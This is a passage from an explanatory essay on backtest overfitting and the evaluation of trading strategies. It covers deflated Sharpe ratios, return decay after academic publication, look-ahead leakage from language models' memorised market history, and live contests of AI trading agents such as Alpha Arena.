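5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

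The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median on the other blocks. If the search finds only noise, the figure should be about 50%, because past success then does not predict later rank.

For the search over random monthly rules, the probability of overfitting was 55%. The winners all had in-sample ratios of at least 1, but they lost money in about 53% of the out-of-sample tests. Bailey and colleagues then created a real pattern by raising the average return in the first days of each simulated month. The best backtest now had a ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from pure noise, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The method could therefore distinguish two searches whose best results had similar ratios. However, the researchers describe rejecting anything above 5% as customary, and that standard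 would have rejected the real pattern.

A high probability of overfitting can also be a false alarm. If all the versions are profitable and about equally good, the winner's later rank is mostly luck, even though any of them would have made money. A low probability can mislead when nearly all the versions are bad, since the winner can keep its high rank while losing money. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing the strategy with the lowest probability of overfitting, because that would make the test itself a target, and they quote Strathern's version of Goodhart's law in support.

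### What happened to real strategies

The company Quantopian let members of the public write and backtest trading algorithms on its website. It kept the algorithms, so its researchers could later run them on prices that the programmers had never seen. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 888 of them. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* gives the backtest period as 2010 to 2015 and the period of the new data as June 2015 to February 2016. Individual measures of backtest performance explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in the same measures on the new data, and for yearly returns the correlation was negative.

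Luck, as well as overfitting, helps explain such a weak link. Over eight months, it moves an annualized Sharpe ratio by about 1.2 in either direction. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, five-year backtests would explain only about 8% of the variation in the later ratios, even if nobody had searched for the best result. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a programmer had run while developing an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtest, which is better evidence that searching did harm.

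Investment banks also sell rules-based strategies to large clients, usually with a backtest. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez examined 215 of these strategies in 2017. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) lists their questions, including whether performance lasted after launch and whether complex strategies were more overfitted. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Overfitting would produce this difference, because a complex rule has more settings to adjust. Some of the general decline may have other causes, such as competitors copying a strategy after its launch.

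A backtest can also mislead when the idea behind it is sound. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, model a researcher at an investment firm who has found a strategy with a true ratio of, say, 0.4. The firm's committee accepts only strategies with a backtested ratio of at least 0.7. If the backtest falls short, the researcher changes a filter or drops a type of asset, keeps changes that raise the result, and stops once it reaches 0.7. In the model, these changes fit only noise and make the strategy slightly worse.

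For typical strategies, the model implies that investors should halve the backtested ratio. Rej and colleagues, who work at the hedge fund company Capital Fund Management, say this matches their experience. The model also predicts that a stricter committee will see more overfitting, because more strategies will fail at first and need improving. For the same reason, longer backtests don't remove the problem. The conclusion assumes that changing a strategy never helps, which the researchers admit may seem pessimistic.

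### Different software, different results

Two people can get different results from the same rule and prices, even if neither searches for the best result. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, one of which they wrote as a reference. They used 180 large US companies, divided into 30 groups, and prices from 2020 to 2024. With no trading costs, all five programs gave identical results. With costs, returns differed between programs by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 of the 15 strategies, but by up to 3.71 points for strategies that traded heavily when costs were highest. No strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another.

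These gaps are small compared with what a search can add. But during quality control, Yin and colleagues also found seven defects in three programs. By default, the popular library Backtrader divides the user's commission rate by 100. A rule that pays 0.1% on its whole portfolio every trading day would lose about 25% of the portfolio's value a year in commission, but the backtest would charge about 0.25% with the default setting. An automated search on this software would favour rules that trade constantly, and neither a deflated Sharpe ratio nor the block-splitting test would reveal why they looked profitable.

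### An AI agent that recorded its own search

An AI agent can test dozens of trading rules before its user sees any results, and the user may never learn how many it discarded. Gencay built a system that automatically records every rule it evaluates. Its agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, assembled rules from a list of approved parts, such as a share's return over the past 252 days. The agent could not write its own code, and none of the parts used information from after the simulated date.

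The agent searched on prices from 2017 to 2021 for 453 large US companies, while Gencay held back the prices from 2022 to 2025. The simulation included realistic trading costs, including commission and the effect of large orders on prices. The agent proposed 100 rules, 99 of them valid, and the record reached 102 tries. The best rule was to bet against recent price movements, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts.

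The correction for 102 tries was large and set the bar at a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, which implies that the recorded ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The winner was 0.48 above the bar, or 1.07 standard errors. That gave it a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, so it failed the test. In the held-out years its ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in four years, while holding the shares in equal amounts earned 40.8%.

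The block-splitting test missed the problem. It estimated only a 1% probability of overfitting, because most of the agent's other rules lost money and the best one kept its rank. When Gencay repeated the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the best rule's ratio went from 0.44 to −0.33.

He also ran five shorter searches with GPT-4.1. The winner of each returned between 26% and 33% on the held-out data, but none passed the correction. They may have had a real edge that the test couldn't detect, although holding the shares would have earned more.

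A second set of experiments used 39 exchange-traded funds, which hold shares, bonds, gold and other assets, and held out the nine years from 2017 to 2025. The agent's best rule lost 21% in that period, and this time the block-splitting test had estimated a high probability of overfitting, at 80%. A portfolio with random weights earned 23%, which could look like modest skill on its own, but a fund that tracked the S&P 500 earned 249%.

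Gencay certified a strategy if the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio was entirely above zero. The S&P 500 fund passed, as did equal holdings of all 39 funds. A well-known trend-following rule earned 55% but failed, because its ratio of 0.49 over nine years gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. Gencay also tested the system he uses for his own trading on a gold fund. The system gained 34% between 2007 and 2016, then lost 13% over the nine held-out years while gold gained 257%.

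In the most useful experiment for judging the corrections, Gencay planted a rule that cheated by using the next day's return, which he had kept off the agent's list. Its ratio was 34.7 on the earlier data and 51.5 on the held-out data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was a perfect 1.00. He reports that it also passed the block-splitting test, as expected, because a rule that uses the next day's return will win in every block.

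These corrections estimate how much luck a search has added, so they can't detect look-ahead leakage. Held-out data can't detect it either if the same leak affects both periods. A ratio of 35 would make any trader suspicious, but a subtler leak might raise a ratio from 0.3 to 1.5 and look like a discovery. Gencay's solution is to restrict the system to a list of approved parts that can't express a leak, but this doesn't remove what a language model learned about past markets in training.

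One researcher did this work with two models, including GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. The agent could use only prices and trading volumes, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that read news or company accounts. The companies came from a current list, which introduces survivorship bias. Gencay argues that this bias makes the agent's rules look better than they are, so their failure is more convincing. But it also makes simply holding the shares look better, so the gap between 4.7% and 40.8% may be too wide.

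### Which tries count

The corrections require a complete count of the tries, which most published backtests don't include. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding the failures to an old fraud in which a swindler emails 10,240 people a forecast for next month's market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the swindler drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and they can't learn from their emails that the other 10,230 people received a wrong one.

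Researchers can unintentionally leave tries out of the count, for example by glancing at a chart and abandoning an idea before running a formal test. They can also inflate the count by adding obviously hopeless versions, which makes the favourite's rank look more reliable in the block-splitting test. Bailey and colleagues therefore say that researchers should include only versions they had reason to try.

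Even with a complete record of the tries, it can be unclear how many were really different. The 99 valid rules from Gencay's agent used only 22 distinct combinations of inputs, though their settings varied. Counting 22 tries instead of 102 would lower the bar from 1.21 to about 0.93 and raise the winner's deflated ratio from 0.86 to about 0.96, just enough to pass. The winning rule did badly on the held-out data, so the stricter count of 102 gave the better answer in this case. Counting near copies as separate tries is cautious, but it will sometimes lead to rejecting a good rule.

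Experts also disagree about what counts as a single try. Some search programs use each result to decide what to test next. Bailey and colleagues would enter only the final result of each such search in the block-splitting table. Gencay counts every evaluation, because each one gave the agent another chance to be lucky.

Nobody can fully count the tries that other people have made. Under Gencay's method, someone who states a single idea in advance and tests it once faces almost no correction. That seems fair to a person who has worked alone, but if 1,000 people each test one idea on the same US share prices and only the successful ones publish, each can truthfully report a single try and face almost no correction. A language model that proposes a trend-following rule on its first attempt can also report a single try, even though it has learned from books and papers about rules that survived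 decades of earlier searches, often on some of the same data.

### Advertising a backtest in the United States

In 2014, Bailey suggested that a body such as Finra, which oversees US brokers, could police mathematical claims in investment marketing. The Financial Times' *When use of pseudo-maths adds up to fraud* (2014) compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of drug advertisements. US rules have since become stricter, but they mainly govern who may see a backtest and what must accompany it.

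The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its current marketing rule for investment advisers in December 2020, and advisers have had to comply since November 2022. The rule treats backtests as "hypothetical performance", together with model portfolios and projected returns, because no real portfolio earned the results. An adviser who advertises such figures must meet three conditions:

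- The adviser must have policies designed to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the people who will see them.
- The advertisement must give them enough information to understand how the adviser calculated the figures and what the adviser assumed.
- They must also get enough information to understand the risks and limits of relying on the figures. For investors in private funds, the adviser may offer to provide this instead.

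When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that advisers would generally be unable to use hypothetical performance in advertisements to a mass audience.

The first enforcement case came in August 2023 against Titan Global Capital Management, which offered investments through a phone app. Titan had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. It based the figure on a hypothetical account's first three weeks and assumed that the same performance would continue for a year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly that figure over a year. Titan agreed to pay an $850,000 penalty and about $192,000 in repaid gains and interest, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

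Futures trading has a separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which requires a standard warning beside simulated results. The warning includes the statement that simulated trading programs are "designed with the benefit of hindsight". Neither regulator's rule expressly requires a seller to state how many versions it tested before choosing the one in the advertisement. A client who wants to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio therefore has to ask for that number and trust the answer.

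## Changing markets and tests of AI traders

Even if the seller truthfully says that the firm tested one version of the rule, on accurate prices, with realistic costs and no leaked information, the client can still lose money. A backtest measures how well a rule suited past markets, and the market may have changed since. The change can come from outside, as with Ines's ferry, but often it happens because other traders have found the same rule.

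For example, a share might fall from $100 to $96 every December, when investors sell losing holdings to reduce their tax, and return to $100 in January. Anyone who buys at $96 makes 4.2%. If enough traders learn this, their purchases will stop the fall at, say, $99, and the remaining gain of 1% may not cover trading costs. A backtest over ten years before this change and two years after it would still show an average gain of 3.6%.

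### Returns after publication

Researchers can measure this decay for ideas from academic finance, because journals record when each idea became public. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price rise. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared returns in the years the original study covered, in the gap before publication (56 months on average), and after publication, up to 2013.

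Using three periods instead of two makes it possible to separate the effects of overfitting and copying. Overfitting should reduce the return as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. Copying should mostly begin after publication. If the return is a fair reward for taking some risk, publication should not change it, since investors will still dislike the risk.

| If the original return came from | Once the sample ends | After publication |
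|---|---|---|
| Overfitting alone | Falls to zero | No further change |
| A reward for risk | No change | No change |
| Wrong prices that traders then correct | No change | Falls |
| What McLean and Pontiff found | 26% lower | 58% lower |

The average return in the original samples was 0.582% a month. It was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, because some traders learn about a study before publication by attending conferences or reading drafts. They therefore estimate that publication accounts for at least the remaining 32 percentage points.

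In the first 12 months after the samples ended, returns were about as high as before. Overfitted patterns should have failed at once, so this suggests that overfitting explains less than 26%. But McLean and Pontiff warn that data from such short periods are noisy.

Cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds over these decades might also have caused the fall in returns after publication, since both would have reduced returns on all such patterns. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared published and not yet published patterns in the same month, which removes the effect of any change that affected all of them equally. Returns after publication were still 53% below the original level.

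Other evidence suggests that traders copied the published patterns. After a pattern was published, trading in the relevant shares increased, and so did bets against the shares it predicted would do badly. Its returns also began to move more closely with those of patterns already published, as they would if the same funds were trading all of them. Returns stayed higher where copying was expensive, such as in volatile shares or those of small companies. Returns fell most for the patterns that had the highest original returns, but this fits both copying and luck, because the best results attract the most copying and also contain the most luck.

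A researcher who found a real pattern in 1990 may still have a poor record by 2010, because later returns depend partly on how many other people read the researcher's paper.

### Adaptive markets

In 2004 the economist Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis as a general explanation of such changes. In his account, traders use rules of thumb that worked in the conditions where they learned them. Competition drives out those whose rules lose money, and then conditions change, partly because of what the surviving traders do. How hard a market is to beat therefore varies over time, and a strategy can lose its edge and regain it after rivals have given up. Blume and Easley's theorems about who ends up with the wealth assume an unlimited future, but in Lo's account the conditions that favour a trader may change before that selection is complete.

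The hypothesis's weakness is that almost any rise or fall in a strategy's profits fits it unless someone predicts the change in advance. New technology makes such a prediction possible. If a tool helps traders read news, the profit from using it should shrink as more of them adopt it.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) make this prediction in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* and provide some evidence for it. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021 to classify headlines about 4,123 US companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, so the training data could not have included the price movements that followed. Portfolios based on GPT-4's classifications matched the direction of the market's first reaction to overnight news on 93.3% of days. Nobody could profit from that reaction, because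 prices had already moved when trading opened, but prices tended to keep drifting in the same direction for another day or two.

A strategy that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day from this drift, before costs. It replaced its holdings every day, so if each purchase or sale cost 0.1%, opening and closing both sides would cost 0.4% a day, more than the strategy earned. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

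The strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio fell throughout the study. The standard errors below are approximate and follow from the length of each period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The gap between the first and last ratios is 5.3, with a standard error of about 2.5, so luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation. The cause of the gap is harder to establish. McLean and Pontiff had 97 patterns with many different publication dates and could compare them within the same month, but language models spread through finance only once, during years when interest rates and much else also changed. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

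### Memorised history

Lopez-Lira and Tang could trust their backtest because it began after the model's training data ended. Starting that late leaves only a few months or years of usable history, so many researchers have tested language models on earlier periods. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor in May 2026 points out that a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on data showing what happened next. This is called look-ahead leakage, and Gencay's planted rule showed that the usual checks don't reliably catch it.

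Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much market history GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, could recall. They named a data series and a date and asked the model for the value. Its average error for the S&P 500's closing level was 0.61% over 8,488 trading days before its training data ended in October 2023, and 16.9% for later days.

A small error doesn't always indicate memory. When the researchers also supplied the two previous closing levels, the error on the later days fell to 0.64%, because an index seldom moves far in a day. The direction of the move is a better test, and traders also need to predict it. With the same two closing levels, GPT-4o got the direction right on 80.8% of the earlier days and 54.4% of the later ones. A backtest on those earlier years could therefore look very profitable even if the model had no forecasting ability.

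Undated news can prompt a model to recall the same information. Shown one day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o identified the year 98.5% of the time and the exact date 47% of the time. For headlines published after its training data ended, these figures fell to 28.8% and 7.9%.

The obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore later events, made no visible difference in one test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. It was right about 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards. For quarters after its training data actually ended, accuracy was 40%, although there were only about six.

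Hiding names and dates also worked badly. The researchers removed the companies, places, numbers and dates from transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their results with investors, but GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also recognised a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and named the right quarter of 2018, from remarks about production delays, a large order and a change in tax law.

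Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue more generally that researchers can't observe how a model would have answered if its training had stopped on the simulated date. They can observe only the model trained on all the data. If that training data included the outcome, a researcher can't tell from a correct forecast alone whether it came from analysis or memory. This applies even when every document given to the model was written before the simulated date. A model trained only on earlier text may interpret a 2007 article about house prices as optimistic, while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may interpret it as ominous.

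By the same argument, failures are ambiguous too. A model told to act as an analyst in 2010 may produce a plausible mistake because a real analyst would have made one. And if a test doesn't bring out a memory, a different question still might. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that researchers should use only data from after the model's training, or models whose training stopped at the right time.

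### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have built date-limited models. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with each version using only text available at a given date. A later paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), adds versions that can follow instructions. One of these was trained only on text up to 1999, so it can be tested on more than two decades of history it has not seen.

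Researchers can also use these models to test how much leakage matters, by running the same strategy with a date-limited model and an ordinary one. When He and colleagues did this for a strategy that predicts the next day's share returns from financial news, the date-limited ChronoBERT achieved a Sharpe ratio comparable to those of leading models. They concluded that the bias from leakage was modest in this case.

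*DatedGPT* (2026) reports a larger bias in some models. For each piece of news, it subtracts the rating that a model trained only on earlier text would give from the latest model's rating. If both models read equally well and the difference predicts returns, the latest model is probably using knowledge of later events. For one model, PIT-4B, the difference predicted returns with a t-statistic of about 11. For ChronoGPT it had no significant effect, which the paper links to that model's weak predictions overall.

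The two findings may be compatible, because a model that predicts little can't gain much from what it has memorised. The task also matters, since few texts record what one small company's shares did on the day after a minor announcement, while thousands describe the crash of March 2020. Modest leakage in a small model that reads headlines is therefore weak evidence that leakage would be modest in a large model that trades the whole market.

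Date-limited models learn from less text than ordinary models, and their builders accept weaker performance to keep later text out, so a poor result may reflect how badly the model reads. The experiment's designers also know what happened after 1999 and may choose a method that suits those events. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead leaves the model as it is and offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation.

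### Two decades instead of six months

Published tests of AI traders have faults besides leakage. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reviewed earlier studies and found that several covered less than a year and fewer than ten shares. The shares were often famous successes such as Tesla and Amazon, and nobody at the time could have picked them on the basis of their later success.

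Li and colleagues first repeated tests of two trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over the half-year from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's designers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla. Li and colleagues got 0.93 when they ran it on GPT-4o mini and 0.40 on the larger GPT-4o, while holding the shares gave −0.34. For Microsoft, the designers had reported 1.44, but the repeat tests gave −0.55 on GPT-4o mini and 0.79 on GPT-4o, both below the 0.97 from holding the shares. The original studies didn't include all their assumptions about costs and interest rates, which may explain part of the difference. Even a true ratio of 2.68 would give an expected t-statistic of only 1.9 after half a year.

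Li and colleagues then built a larger test called FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024. At the start of each period, they chose shares from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later failed. When they picked five at random, holding them gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The agents also trailed when they picked shares that had recently risen or shares with steady prices. FinMem traded far too much, and its commissions as a share of the money invested were five to nine times FinAgent's.

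The agents did worse than holding in both good and bad years. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, holding had an average ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In bear markets, which Li and colleagues define as years with a fall of at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. They conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because only 2008 meets their definition of a bear market in the period studied (2022 just missed it).

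Li and colleagues also attribute the results to "a lack of genuine skill", because neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. But FinAgent's alpha on shares that had recently risen was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35, which implies a standard error of about seven percentage points. Most fund managers would be very pleased with a true alpha of 6%, yet an alpha of that size would usually not have been statistically significant in this test.

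The language models had probably read about much of the period they were trading. Li and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because leakage should have helped the agents and they still lost to a passive investor. That result makes the original claims harder to defend. But if Lopez-Lira and colleagues are right that failures on remembered years are ambiguous too, the backtest can't establish how the agents would trade in a year they had never read about.

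In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) designed a backtest to avoid look-ahead, for example by releasing each news story at its time of publication. Many backtests match news to prices by date alone, so an agent can act on an evening announcement at that afternoon's price. Wang tested six models in a rally, a bear market and a crash, for 91 runs in total. No run had a significant alpha, and the agents' picks did no better than random shares from the same industries. The agents bought the companies with the most positive news, but they earned as much when Wang removed the headlines.

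Two runs of the same model, differing only in the random numbers used to generate its answers, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A ranking based on one run per model could therefore reverse if the organisers ran the test again. Repeating runs averages out this randomness, but the 91 runs still cover only three periods of market history.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that language models can beat the market, but not reliably when they work alone. Simple conversational prompts gave inconsistent excess returns, and the paper recommends guided analysis, verified data and human oversight. Any profit earned that way is partly due to the people who provide this support, as it was in the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser.

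### Alpha Arena

A live contest avoids leakage because future prices can't be in a model's training data. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) ("What did two seasons of Alpha Arena find?"), the first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, and could borrow to take positions of up to 20 times their capital. All six had the same instructions and market data, but no news.

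| Model | Return after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

The LLMs in the crypto trading contest together lost 28% of the money. The winner's lead depended heavily on the closing date, because on 27 October Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

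Even without that swing, 17 days is far too short to measure skill. Cryptocurrency trades every day, so the contest covered 17/365 of a year. A trader with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, which is exceptional, has an expected t-statistic of 2 × √(17/365), or 0.43. Such a trader would lose money in about one contest in three. Against five rivals with no edge who took similar risks, the exceptional trader would win about 27% of the time, compared with 17% for a trader picked at random from the six. The true ratio would have to be above 9 for the expected t-statistic to reach 2 within 17 days.

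The large losses are also weak evidence about forecasting skill. If a coin's price moves by 3% in a day, an account holding a position worth ten times its capital gains or loses 30%, so two or three bad days could produce any of the losses in the table. The losses do show that the accounts took enormous risks, which a sensible trader would avoid whatever the forecast.

The fees are more informative because they depend less on luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, or 13% of its starting money, in less than three weeks. Nof1 said that in early runs the agents took quick, tiny gains "that fees erased". Frequent trading doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. Qwen3-Max made only 43 trades but paid the most in fees, $1,654, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 38 and lost almost a third of its money.

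The next contest, season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of US technology shares, and each model ran four accounts of $10,000. One had the basic rules, one had strict limits on losses, one let the model see how its rivals were doing, and one allowed maximum borrowing. ThinkAdvisor reports that only six of the 32 accounts made money, and that all 32 together lost about a third of their capital.

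If each account had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, six or fewer winners out of 32 would occur about once in 3,700 contests. But all the accounts traded the same few shares over the same fortnight, and each model ran four accounts. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the 32 accounts would provide about as much information as two independent ones. Fees would also push the share of winners below half, even without bad forecasts.

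The models' behaviour changed as much as their rank between the two contests. Qwen, the cautious winner of the first season, made 1,418 trades in one season 1.5 account. Under the same rules, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and gained 34.6%, the best result of the contest. Grok may have traded less because it could see its rivals' results, but Sina notes that the experiment can't establish this. Each model ran only once under each set of rules, so the difference may also be like the one Wang found between two runs of the same model.

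### Other live tests

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a longer contest in Hong Kong, in which ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, the most of any model, although a passage on risk in the same announcement attributes the strongest return to Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4.6 made more than 1,000 trades and had one of the larger losses.

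Over six weeks, a true annual Sharpe ratio of 2 gives an expected t-statistic of about 0.7. Ten equally skilled traders would typically produce the gap of 25 percentage points between first and last if luck gave their results a standard deviation of eight points. An investor's results would vary by roughly that much over six weeks if they borrowed to hold three times their capital in an ordinary currency pair, whose returns have a standard deviation of about 8% a year.

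HKU Business School notes that the models' trading ranking didn't fully match their scores on its reasoning tests, and suggests that static tests don't measure some abilities that trading requires. That may be true, but luck over six weeks would produce the same mismatch even if reasoning ability completely determined trading skill. The school warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of long-term ability.

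*LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models that traded shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money from 13 April to 13 May 2026. It measured their profit, how well they used tools and memory, and whether they obeyed rules. The models ranked differently on return and on tool use. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for tool use, 0.894 out of 1, but only 0.634 for obeying rules. An agent uses its tools many times in a month, so these scores probably become stable much sooner than its profit, but someone must first decide which behaviour deserves a high score.

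Some companies run far more agents than any contest does. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents based on the model Qwen3-235B traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in early 2026. A second group, built by users, traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money and trailed a benchmark based on ordinary investors. The first group's result is less certain than it would be with 3,505 independent accounts, because a correlation of just 0.1 between the accounts would make them equivalent to about ten independent ones.

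The broadest count comes from Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle and followed 11 contests in which AI models traded or made other market bets. ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The median is more informative than the winner's result because one lucky account can't move it far. If each contest's median had an even chance of being positive, two or fewer of the 11 would be positive about 3% of the time. But the contests weren't independent, and some covered the same falling markets. Most human day traders also lose money, so a negative median doesn't distinguish the models from them.

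Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Moran thinks the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to run data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it. The public record would then leave out the successes, the reverse of survivorship bias. His suspicion is reasonable, but the lack of public successes isn't evidence for it, because there would also be none if nobody had succeeded.

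### Judging a model before its replacement arrives

Organisers can reduce the effect of luck by comparing models on the same days, as Alpha Arena does, because some of the market's movements then cancel out. Suppose two models' returns each have a standard deviation of 20% a year and a correlation of 0.9, and one model's true average return is five percentage points a year higher. The difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of about 9%, so it takes 25 years of results to have an 80% chance of detecting the better model's advantage. It would take 250 years if the models' returns were uncorrelated.

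A larger number of independent decisions would help more. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha tests whether models can predict the direction of company earnings relative to analysts' estimates, and ChatGPT was right 68% of the time for the last quarter of 2025. If the test covered 400 companies, the standard error of that figure would be about 2.3 percentage points. The firm would still need to compare the result with a simple rule, such as always guessing the more common direction. The test is more precise than a profit figure, but it doesn't measure profit, because a correct earnings forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

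Nof1 plans a longer second season that will include comparisons such as buying and holding, but Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that it had not started. Reliably detecting even a true Sharpe ratio of 2 takes about two years, but the models in the first season were several generations old after little more than a year, and those in the Hong Kong contest became outdated even sooner. Their losses therefore don't show how well current models trade.

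## Raising profit without the intended skill

Even if a model stayed in use for decades and its profits were too large and regular to be luck, its owner would still need to know how it made them. Traders and managers can raise profit by hiding a risk, by delaying costs until after their performance is judged, by exploiting a gap between sales and good service, or by gaining at the expense of customers, suppliers and rivals. These are Goodhart effects when people do them to raise the score. They differ in whether the profit is illusory or is real but earned in a way nobody wanted to reward.

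### A fund that sells crash insurance

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), Andrew Lo invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners, whose manager needs no opinion about any company or the economy. The fund regularly sells put options on the S&P 500, which pay the buyer if the index falls by more than about 7%. The buyer pays a premium for each option, and the fund keeps all of it unless the index falls that far.

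Lo simulated the fund from 1992 to 1999. It returned an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the index, and lost money in only six of the 96 months. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.94, which over eight years gives a t-statistic of about 5.5, so an investor who tested the record for luck would have been very impressed. The fund lost 18% in its worst month, but those years contained nothing like October 1987, when the index fell more than 20% in a day.

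The fund's average return overstated what an investor could expect in the long run, because part of the premiums it received was payment for a loss that had not happened yet. An auditor could still confirm that the fund had received every premium.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked whether clients could write a contract that would keep such managers away. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) compares a skilled manager with a mimic, who can't forecast anything but can copy a skilled manager's record by betting against a rare event.

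For example, a mimic with $100 million of clients' money sells insurance against an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. The mimic collects $11.1 million in premiums and promises to pay out $111.1 million if the event happens, which is everything the fund then holds. The price is fair, since 10% of $111.1 million is $11.1 million. The fund gains 11.1% in a year without the event, but the clients lose everything if it happens.

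The chance of five years without the event is 0.9^5, so 59% of mimics will have a clean five-year record. If 50 of 1,000 managers can really earn 11.1% a year without the risk and the other 950 are mimics, about 561 mimics will match the skilled managers' returns exactly. Only 8% of the managers with clean records will be skilled, and no statistical test of their returns can distinguish them from the mimics.

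Now suppose that clients pay a bonus of 20% of the gains, but only after five years. A fund that survives will have grown from $100 million to $169.4 million, so the bonus is $13.9 million. The delay doesn't remove the mimic's incentive, because a 59% chance of that bonus is worth $8.2 million on average. The clients pay the bonus even though they gain nothing on average from the bets themselves.

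To remove the mimic's expected profit of $8.2 million, the clients would need to impose a $20 million penalty for failure, which has a 41% chance of happening. The mimic would have to deposit this money in advance, because nothing will be left in the fund after a failure. But a skilled manager with $20 million could invest it privately, gain 69.4% in five years and make the same $13.9 million. A deposit large enough to deter the mimic would therefore also remove the skilled manager's reason to work for clients.

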